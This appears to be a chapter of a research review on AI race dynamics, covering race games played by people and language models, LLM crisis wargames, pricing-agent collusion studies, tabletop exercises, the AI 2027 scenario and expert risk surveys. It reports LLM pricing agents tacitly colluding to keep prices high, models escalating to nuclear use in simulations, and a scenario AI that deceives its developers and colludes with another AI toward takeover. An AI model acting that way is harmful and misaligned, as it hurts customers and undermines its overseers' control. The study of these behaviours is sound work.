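With strong copying (β = 2), the winning rule depends on the maximum risk. When that risk is below about 20 per cent, most players always move unsafely. Between 20 and 60 per cent, most start unsafely and then copy. Above 60 per cent, most start safely and then copy.

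Unconditional safety never lasts, because it is easy to exploit. An opponent who moves unsafely once and safely afterwards finishes half a step ahead and wins the 100 points. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum, that opponent has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The rule that starts safely and then copies its opponent does well at high risk because, against an unsafe opponent, it stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it never wins and never faces the setback. This advantage comes from the game's design, since the company in second place in a real race could also cause an accident.

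The model with strong copying predicts that players will move unsafely 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels, whereas people averaged between 56 and 64 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han get much closer by lowering β, the strength of copying, to 0.01 and letting players switch at random 5 per cent of the time. At that β, a player has a 62 per cent chance of copying a rule that earns 50 points more and a 50 per cent chance of copying one that earns the same. The fit shows that imitation this noisy could have produced the human pattern, but many other explanations could also fit three averages so close together.

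### The same race with language models

In August 2026, a group that included both experimenters had language models play the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 human players with 420 records of models playing against copies of themselves, 60 from each of seven models. Most of the models were small and cheap, but the seven also included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

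Over the first five rounds, people moved unsafely 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The next table compares two of the models with the people and the evolutionary model. For comparison, two players who always move safely can expect 59 points each.

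| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always move unsafely | Unsafe moves: people | Evolutionary model, strong copying | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.2 | 64% | 99% | 12% | 100% |
| 60% | 27.2 | 56% | 98% | 15% | 72% |
| 90% | 6.8 | 56% | 2% | 15% | 54% |

GPT-5-nano's play hardly changed with the risk, while Gemini 3 Flash played more safely as the risk rose. Opus 5's play changed most, with unsafe moves in essentially every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This makes sense because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones at 10 per cent risk and far worse at 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to behave roughly as Opus 5 did.

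People and models differed more in how varied their play was than in their averages. GPT-5.4-nano's average almost equals the human one, but individual people differed far more from each other than copies of one model did, so sixty runs of one model are a much narrower sample than sixty people. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the opening five rounds by similarity of play and found eleven groups. People appeared in all eleven, while every record from Opus 5 and 93 per cent of those from Sonnet 5 fell into two, both of which began with a safe move by each player.

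Models also did what their instructions implied. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company executive's attitude to risk, using a six-step scale. Moving from "very cautious" to "very bold" raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had almost no correlation with unsafe moves (−0.015). The two results aren't really comparable, because the sentence in the prompt is close to an order, while willingness to gamble is a trait people bring to the game.

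It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only in Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Irrelevant wording also affected its play. When the prompt presented the race as a story about technology, Qwen never moved unsafely at any level of risk, but under other stories with identical rules it did so up to about a third of the time. When the two moves were called P and Q, the choice of story changed how Qwen played only when P was the safe move.

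The share of unsafe moves didn't consistently rise or fall as the number of players grew. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. This doesn't contradict the mathematical models in which extra competitors raise the danger, because adding players to this game also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt, and each combination of AI model, group size and risk had only ten races.

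The results for players' position were also mixed. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, which looks like a fear of falling behind. With a bold persona the order reversed, to 63 per cent for leaders and 50 per cent for players in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that bold players become leaders because unsafe moves are faster, so the reversal may reflect which players get ahead rather than how leading affects them. The same problem makes the human result harder to interpret.

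### Crisis games between AI-run states

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models run eight fictional countries in simulated international crises. Each turn, a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from diplomatic messages to nuclear strikes. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as a historical record and as a design for new experiments.

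It also had no human players, which makes it hard to tell whether the models or the scenarios caused the results. For *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. In the discussions the models simulated, team members agreed with one another far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

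That last result is the opposite of what happened in the race, where one sentence about risk could change nearly every move. The models and tasks differed, and a label for a member of a simulated team may matter less than a description of the person whose decision the model is making. A result about personas in one game may not hold in another.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran another version in 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and none chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a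 deadline.

Payne's games began with two nuclear powers already in confrontation and offered a ladder of actions that included nuclear use, and nobody would die whatever the models chose, so the figure of 95 per cent isn't an estimate of what an AI adviser would do in a real crisis. The deadline result is more informative because it comes from comparing the same model with and without a time limit. It suggests that evaluators could easily miss dangerous behaviour if they test a model only when it has plenty of time, but the comparison needs repeating because there were so few games.

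### Buyers who take the first offer

Miscoordination has had less attention. The best-known experiment is *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025. Some AI agents act for customers who want a particular service, and others act for businesses that offer it. A good match benefits both sides, so they have little reason to fight. The best models came close to the ideal result when the market gave them the right businesses to choose from, but did much worse as the number of options grew.

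The models also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. Answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. If real customers delegated their shopping to such agents, businesses would have a strong incentive to compete on response time, and a firm that took a few seconds longer to prepare a good offer would lose sales. This pressure would come from the buyers' software, so the software's developers could presumably remove it by making the agents wait for several offers, but most causes of a race are harder to remove.

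### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Competition between firms normally benefits their customers, and pricing agents can weaken it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language models set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to make. If a firm charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the firm sells

100 × exp[(2 − *p*)/0.25] / (exp[(2 − *p*)/0.25] + exp[(2 − *r*)/0.25] + 1)

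Neither model is given this formula. Each receives both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and keeps notes from one period to the next. The models can't message each other, and neither is told that its rival is a computer.

If the firms compete for a single period, each should charge about 1.47 and earn about 22. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. But if one firm drops its price to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.92, its profit for the period rises to about 40 and the other's falls to about 17. This is a prisoner's dilemma that benefits customers, because each firm's incentive to undercut the other pushes prices down.

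Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned cooperating with the rival. The first ended with a warning against actions "which undermine profitability", while the second included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. In the original runs, which used GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought total profits close to monopoly levels.

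The models' notes suggest that one reason was concern about price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the period again. The agent set a substantially higher price than before. Such a rerun gives much stronger causal evidence than anything in the race experiment with human participants. But concern about price wars can't be the whole explanation, because the models mentioned them in less than 0.3 per cent of their sentences.

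Telling the models to value early profits more than later ones had no visible effect. The average price was 1.685 with that instruction and 1.689 without it. The instruction should have made the models more willing to undercut, because a future price war would then matter less.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so the effect persisted after two years of progress in the models. The new runs didn't include the second prompt, so they don't show whether wording matters as much for GPT-5.2 as it did for GPT-4.

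A replication with another company's model found a weaker effect. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the first prompt. Prices with that prompt were above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5 per cent. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level, so there was nothing resembling collusion. Prices in such a market may therefore depend on which model the firms use.

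Collusion takes other forms too. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues had two models bid against each other in auctions. The researchers' prompts included a reminder either that lower bids bring higher profits or that higher bids win more often. The bidders' average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6 per cent with the second.

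### What stops the agents colluding

Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging the firms the damages they could expect to pay if a regulator caught them brought prices close to that level and removed the significant difference between the two prompts. A third seller that entered the market and set random prices had the strongest effect, driving prices below the level that theory predicts for that market. Garra describes the evidence as preliminary.

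A warning worked much better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). When the prompt told agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05, barely above cost. The two studies used different models and different instructions, so a regulator can't conclude from them whether warnings work. Prices that close to cost aren't obviously a success, because a firm that overreacts to a warning may not earn enough to stay in business.

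In the same study, pairs of identical agents that took future profits into account kept prices high, and making the agents different from each other weakened the effect. Fish and colleagues found that when one firm used the first prompt and its rival used the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, although the firm with the higher price earned less. So an industry in which every firm buys the same pricing agent looks riskier for customers than one with a variety of agents, but variety does not guarantee competitive prices.

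The pricing agents and the people in the race both tended to follow their rivals. Fish and colleagues' agents raised prices after a rival did and lowered them after a cut, and the people responded to unsafe moves with unsafe moves. This habit can support restraint in a race and high prices in a market. Transparency helps Alder and Birch trust each other's caution, but it would also help their pricing agents keep prices high. A regulator would therefore want companies to share test results but not planned prices.

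### How far the results carry over

The race between people was a 20-minute task in which the winner's prize was worth £2. A board deciding whether to delay a release has billions at stake. It also has lawyers, investors and weeks to think. The higher stakes could make the board more careful than the players, or more desperate. The players were also anonymous and met only once, whereas the managers of AI companies know each other and will compete for years, which gives them more reason to protect a reputation for keeping promises.

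The button labels may also have affected the results. Players chose between "safe" and "unsafe", but real managers never see their options labelled so clearly. They choose between shipping on Tuesday and running another round of tests, and they can persuade themselves that either is safe. The labels may therefore have made people more cautious than they would be at work. Developers train language models to avoid harm, so the models may react to the word "unsafe" itself. The results with P and Q suggest that such details can matter a lot.

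A researcher can simulate thousands of races with chatbots overnight for the price of a few human players, and Garra's whole pricing project cost about $100. But chatbots lack the variety of human players, even when their averages match. This is an important flaw because a race may depend on its most reckless competitor, and a simulation in which every company behaves alike could leave that competitor out. The experts in Lamparth's study are better stand-ins for a government than either students or chatbots, but they too knew that the crisis was fictional.

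The pricing experiments avoid this problem because they don't use language models to represent people. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, so the models in the experiments resemble tools already in use. But real markets have more sellers, changing costs and customers who complain, and evidence about them has to come from market data. The mechanism may not be peculiar to chatbots, though. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which those with higher cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others undercut their competitors more and got into more price wars.

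The same reasoning applies to races and crises if companies and governments let AI agents make more of the decisions. Experiments on Claude or GPT are a poor imitation of a boardroom now, but they would become more realistic if the agent did part of the board's work. To be useful, an experiment would need the same model, instructions and information that the company uses. Companies rarely publish their instructions, and changing a single sentence in the instructions moved some models from almost never taking a risk to almost always taking one.

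## Wargames, written scenarios and expert surveys

Players in the race experiment chose between two buttons, but a government that hears of a breakthrough in a rival country has to think up its own options, argue about them and guess what the rival will do next. Wargames let people rehearse this, scenario writers work through it on paper, and surveys collect experts' estimates. All three methods rely on human judgement, so the results depend on who takes part and what the organisers assumed beforehand.

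### Playing out a race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn, every team decides what research to fund and which policies to adopt. Teams can negotiate with one another, and they announce some of their moves but tell only the facilitators about others. The facilitators then work out how the moves interact, roll dice where success is uncertain, and describe the state of the world at the start of the next turn.

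Suppose the Chinese team secretly tries to steal a model from Alphabet. The facilitators have to decide how likely the theft is to succeed, how much time it saves and whether Alphabet notices. If Alphabet notices, its team may ask the US government for help, or keep quiet for fear of regulation. No set of rules could cover all of this, so the facilitators have to use their judgment, and their beliefs about AI affect who wins.

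The organisers reviewed 43 games played over four years, relying on the facilitators' experience. Races made the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The organisers concluded that cooperation between states is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests are hard to align with national ones.

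These lessons are reasonable, but the games are a weak test of them. If the facilitators think theft is easy, thefts will tend to succeed and cybersecurity will matter in the game. Running 43 games doesn't make up for having only one real history, because the games all follow similar rules about how AI improves. A better test would have facilitators who expect AI to spread slowly run half the games, and see whether agreements still broke down. The players' own choices are more informative, since nobody told them to seek agreements, but people who volunteer for a game about AI risk may be unusually keen on agreements.

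### Two hours in the Situation Room

RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government, runs shorter games called "Day After AGI" exercises. According to RAND, participants simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and face an acute crisis. RAND's Rich Girven reported that by October 2025 the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Sessions last two hours, so the total of more than 1,400 player hours implies about 13 players per session. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of sessions has since reached the hundreds.

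The crises vary. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the president. The proposals in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) include better biological surveillance, early warning and counterintelligence, along with playbooks for using them.

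*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the result most relevant to competition: participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by "AGI". Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. A government that believes in a large first-mover advantage can therefore skip some of the checks that might have shown the belief to be wrong.

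The finding doesn't establish whether the definition or the preference for aggressive action came first. Someone who already favours aggressive action may adopt the definition that justifies it. An organiser could test this by giving half the groups a definition in which the first builder wins everything and the other half one in which rivals catch up within months.

All the players in a RAND session are also on the same side. China appears in the briefing, but nobody plays China and responds to the other players' moves. The exercise can show how American officials might reason about a race. Intelligence Rising can also show rivals misunderstanding each other, such as when one team mistakes another's defensive move for an attack. Neither game puts a player's own career, money or country at risk.

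### How *AI 2027* was written

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group extrapolated trends in computing power and AI abilities, ran tabletop games and asked many outside readers for comments. It wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next.

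In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, while China steals one of its models and stays close behind. In autumn 2027, staff find evidence that OpenBrain's newest system is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice.

In the race ending, the committee fears losing its lead and carries on. The system builds a successor to serve its own aims, reaches an understanding with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the system, combines American companies' computing power and brings in outside researchers. They build a system whose reasoning people can read, and then more powerful ones that obey the committee. China doesn't slow down in either ending.

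The slowdown ending requires staff to notice the deception before the system can act on it, a few months of extra work to be enough to make superintelligence obedient, and the American lead to be large enough to allow that delay. Even then, a small committee controls the most powerful technology in the world, which is close to the concentration of power that worries Barak. The ending is not intended as a recommendation.

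Readers can also take *AI 2027* as an argument for racing. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it, and then asked what would happen if America paused and China didn't. If officials expect China to race whatever they do, a warning against racing may strengthen the case for it. Merton worried about this kind of forecast, but nobody has measured whether *AI 2027* changed any government's plans.

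The AI Futures Project also runs the scenario as a game. Play begins around April 2027 because, it says, that is the last part of the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. At that point in the story, AI can do much of the work of a research engineer, no company has good enough security to keep China out, and the race is tightening. Most games end with superintelligence. All of them involve cyberattacks, some involve an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. This variety suggests that the two published endings cover only a small part of what might follow. The frequency of superintelligence is much less informative, because a game that starts that late assumes most of the progress towards it.

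### Grading the predictions

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* contains forecasts that anyone can check. It predicted, for example, that coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025. The best published score that summer was about 75 per cent.

Early in 2026, the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. If that pace held, a milestone that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after about three. That is a fairly good result for such a specific forecast, although the authors assessed it themselves, and they had more room to be generous in judging a prediction "on schedule" than in reporting a test score.

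Their expectations have since changed. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) said the group tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. That summer, its members' median dates for AI that fully automates coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. By November, Kokotajlo thought the rapid acceleration of AI research would come in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

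The grades so far cover only the opening of the story, where the authors could extend existing trends. They provide little evidence on the questions about competition, which are whether a committee would vote to continue and whether a slowdown would make the system safe. The authors thought that prediction became much less reliable once the story reached those questions.

Detail also makes a story easier to believe while making it less likely to be true. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is only about 11 per cent. Tetlock's experts overestimated the likelihood of branching stories about Canada for much the same reason. Kokotajlo's group can fairly answer that the improbability of this one sequence isn't reassuring, because many others would lead to a similar disaster. But estimating the probability of disaster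 then requires a judgement about all the sequences together, and one story isn't enough to base that on.

### Three companies and a 75 per cent risk

The AI Futures Project gave such a judgement in August 2026 in *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes ways for the US government to slow AI development. Under the most ambitious proposal, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would set a limit. A company would have to make a safety case. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a safety case as a structured and auditable argument that a system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, given how the company will deploy it.

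Gan's model takes its three companies, 18 months and 75 per cent risk from the proposal's worked example. The 18 months are the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The 75 per cent is the risk of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed. The assessors in the example think the country could use safety cases to reduce that risk to around 40 per cent and still stay ahead of China, which would mean an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month.

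The figures are consistent if the 1 per cent limit applies to each company. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 42 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). At full speed, the risk would be about 2.5 per cent per company per month. But the rule is meant to lengthen the period. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing alone, and if the period grew to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the monthly rate.

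All these risk figures are judgements. The AI Futures Project introduces its figures of 75 and 40 per cent "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. It has a model of how limits on computing power would affect speed, but the two percentages are not based on measurements. Paul Christiano, whose argument about measurable goals appeared earlier and who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a lower figure in lectures that 80,000 Hours republished as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He put the chance of takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

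Either number would justify drastic action, so the gap between them may not matter much to someone who accepts the reasoning behind both. It matters more that many people don't accept it. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written in the Breakthrough Journal by longtime critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe, calls for examining the particular routes to disaster and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" figures. The critics say they have no special expertise in AI, but they do think criminals and governments could do terrible damage with it. Their request is fair here, because the example gives no breakdown of the 75 per cent that a critic could test.

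The example also allows far more risk than the phrase "safety case" may suggest. The forum post proposes that a strong safety case might have to show a total existential risk below 0.25 per cent over a company's whole lifetime. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company would reach that limit in about a week. The group accepts so much risk because it expects China to catch up within about a year if America halts. The 40 per cent figure therefore already reflects competition, and a different guess about China's speed would change it.

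### What 272 experts said about competition

Surveys at least show how far such judgements vary. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

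The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally grave loss such as the collapse of democracy worldwide, which is a much lower threshold than human extinction. They did this twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risks and then assuming that organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

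One of the 24 risks was competition, which the researchers defined as AI developers or states rushing to build and use AI for advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, level at the top of the list with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe experts gave to some of these risks.

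| Risk | Business as usual | Practical mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition shows one of the largest falls, but the second column assumes that organisations and governments make the effort, and companies in a prisoner's dilemma may not. The experts may have meant that a common rule would work well, or that companies could do a lot by themselves. The survey doesn't show which, because the researchers kept the description brief and different experts may have pictured different policies. Saeri and colleagues add that a risk that starts higher also has more room to fall.

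The categories also overlap. A race causes harm mostly by leading someone to release a dangerous system, and an expert could also count that harm under dangerous capabilities. So we can't add the 16.6 per cent to the other figures, or read it as the risk that would disappear if the race ended. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not in the top five. They may have thought of it as a cause of other harms, or those who specialise in it may worry about it more.

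The experts assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues link this to the externality problem. Some experts mentioned race pressures in their comments, but the questions about responsibility did not test whether competition prevents developers from fulfilling theirs.

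### Who answered, and how accurate they might be

The researchers could track 826 invitations, of which 163 (20 per cent) led to a completed survey. Other participants joined through a public form or professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend three rounds rating its dangers, and 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

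They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large tournament on existential risks in 2022, later found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. For instance, both had thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. A good record on questions such as elections therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. Even people who forecast AI's mathematical results well may not be good at forecasting whether companies will deploy a system too early.

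Surveying more experts improves accuracy less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts had a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the average of 272 experts would be about as accurate as the average of three or four experts with unrelated errors. Nobody knows the real correlation. The survey's confidence interval for competition, 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, measures how much the average might change with a different selection of similar experts. It does not account for mistakes they all share.

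Experts and scenario writers probably share some mistakes. Many of the panellists also co-wrote the study, as did The Anh Han, who helped design the race experiment. Mother Jones describes the organisations most worried about existential risk as a small world. Scenario writers also read much the same material. For example, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built a set of AI scenarios on sources such as the research group Epoch AI, Stanford's AI Index and the International AI Safety Report. These are good sources, but when several scenarios rely on the same few, their agreement adds little evidence.

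Much of the new alarm in November 2026 came from one report. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic withheld the most important data as commercially sensitive. OpenAI then published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase on a similar measure. If two forecasters both rely on the METR report, their forecasts are not independent, and neither forecaster has seen the evidence that would settle whether the report is right.

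### Finding options instead of predicting

People who run these exercises often say that they aren't trying to predict the future. The Centre for Future Generations says that its scenarios show how different assumptions lead to different policy problems, "rather than predicting a single outcome". CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary and a foundation for more detailed planning. It is based on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. An exercise can succeed even if nothing in it happens, provided that it reveals an option or a misunderstanding that people would otherwise have missed.

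RAND's "Two Moonshots" result is an example. Officials who mean different things by AGI can argue for hours about how to respond without noticing that they disagree about what has happened, and it is better to discover this in a game than in a real crisis. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a similar problem among people who work on strategy, where some want a national project to win the race, others want international coordination, and the two groups talk past each other. It sorts these strategies into Plans A to D so that people can at least tell which one they are discussing.

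Writing a plan out in full can also expose its problems. Kokotajlo's group calls this "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes as testing a policy by detailing how it would work in practice. The group did this in July 2026 with a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. While the agreement lasts, both countries accumulate computing power that they may not use for AI research. If it then collapses, they could use that stockpile to race much faster than before. Someone who only called for a pause could easily have overlooked this problem. To keep either country from gaining an advantage from the stockpile by breaking the deal, the group proposed "mutually assured compute destruction".

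Other gaps remained in the written plan. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's later post on domestic rules, one reader estimated that the United States would need four to six years to turn such a proposal into an enforceable rule, longer than the authors expect to have. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Readers can debate this because the proposal specifies who is supposed to do what. A wargame with lawyers and congressional staff could examine the question in more detail.

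The reply doesn't excuse everything, however. *AI 2027* was presented as a best guess and is filled with dated forecasts, so critics are entitled to judge it as a prediction. People also cite numbers outside the exercises that produced them, as Gan did with the 75 per cent. CIGI's report recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because they are increasingly plausible, which is a claim about the future.

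If a game is meant to reveal options, organisers can check whether it does. They could ask participants to write down, before and after the game, what they would do and what they expect the other side to do, then compare the answers with those of similar people who had only read a briefing. A few months later, they could find out whether anyone had changed a real plan. If the briefing worked just as well, ministries could use it instead of the game.

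## Comparisons with earlier technologies

History can show how competitors behave under real pressure, unlike wargames, where players lose nothing if they choose badly. The people who built the atomic bomb or designed the Boeing 737 MAX had careers, money and lives at stake. But they were not competing over AI, and writers usually pick their examples knowing how each one ended.

When comparing AI with earlier technologies, it is better to choose cases for how they began than for how they ended, and then to look for counterexamples. Suppose a writer argues that rivalry makes companies careless, and lists four industries in which disaster followed fierce competition. The list leaves out industries that competed just as fiercely without a disaster. If there were 16 of those, the risk was one in five. The writer would also need to know how often disasters happened without rivalry, because if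 that was also one in five, rivalry made no difference.

The earlier technology must also resemble AI in the features that produce the effect being studied. Missiles are very different from language models, but we can still learn from a missile race how competitors misjudge their rivals, if those rivals were about as hard to observe as AI developers are. For competition, the features that matter most are the number of competitors, how well they can see each other's progress, the cost of entry, and who bears the harm.

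### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

In 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a Nazi monopoly drove most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). But Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, because his advisers expected it to take three or four years and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The United States continued its own project and spent 0.4 per cent of its GDP on it in 1944. Germany, the rival that had justified the project, surrendered three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, but the work continued.

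Given how little the scientists knew in 1942, they were probably right to start work on a bomb, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts. Even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was a good reason to build one first. The case supports finding out what a rival is doing, and reconsidering once that is known, more than it supports ignoring rivals.

The missile gap is a measurable example of the same mistake. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile, and many Americans came to believe the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. The next table compares the forecasts US intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

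| Middle of | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of declassified CIA documents, Bird and Bird blame U.S. overestimates of the Soviet missile force on Soviet secrecy, false boasts by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and biased analysis. The U.S. armed services supplied much of the analysis and knew it would affect their budgets. In a later estimate, the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large threat, expected about 200 Soviet missile launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50.

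Some evidence suggested otherwise. A panel advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but had seen only 15 by late August and concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. When the CIA's director presented the new view in January 1960, senators were sceptical and wanted to know why the agency had changed the measure it used.

To show that Soviet missiles were absent, the analysts needed photographs of every place where they might be. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. By September 1961, according to the State Department's text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still believed there were about 50. Better information also corrected the agencies'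 forecast for mid-1963, which was 75 to 125 launchers. The actual number was 91.

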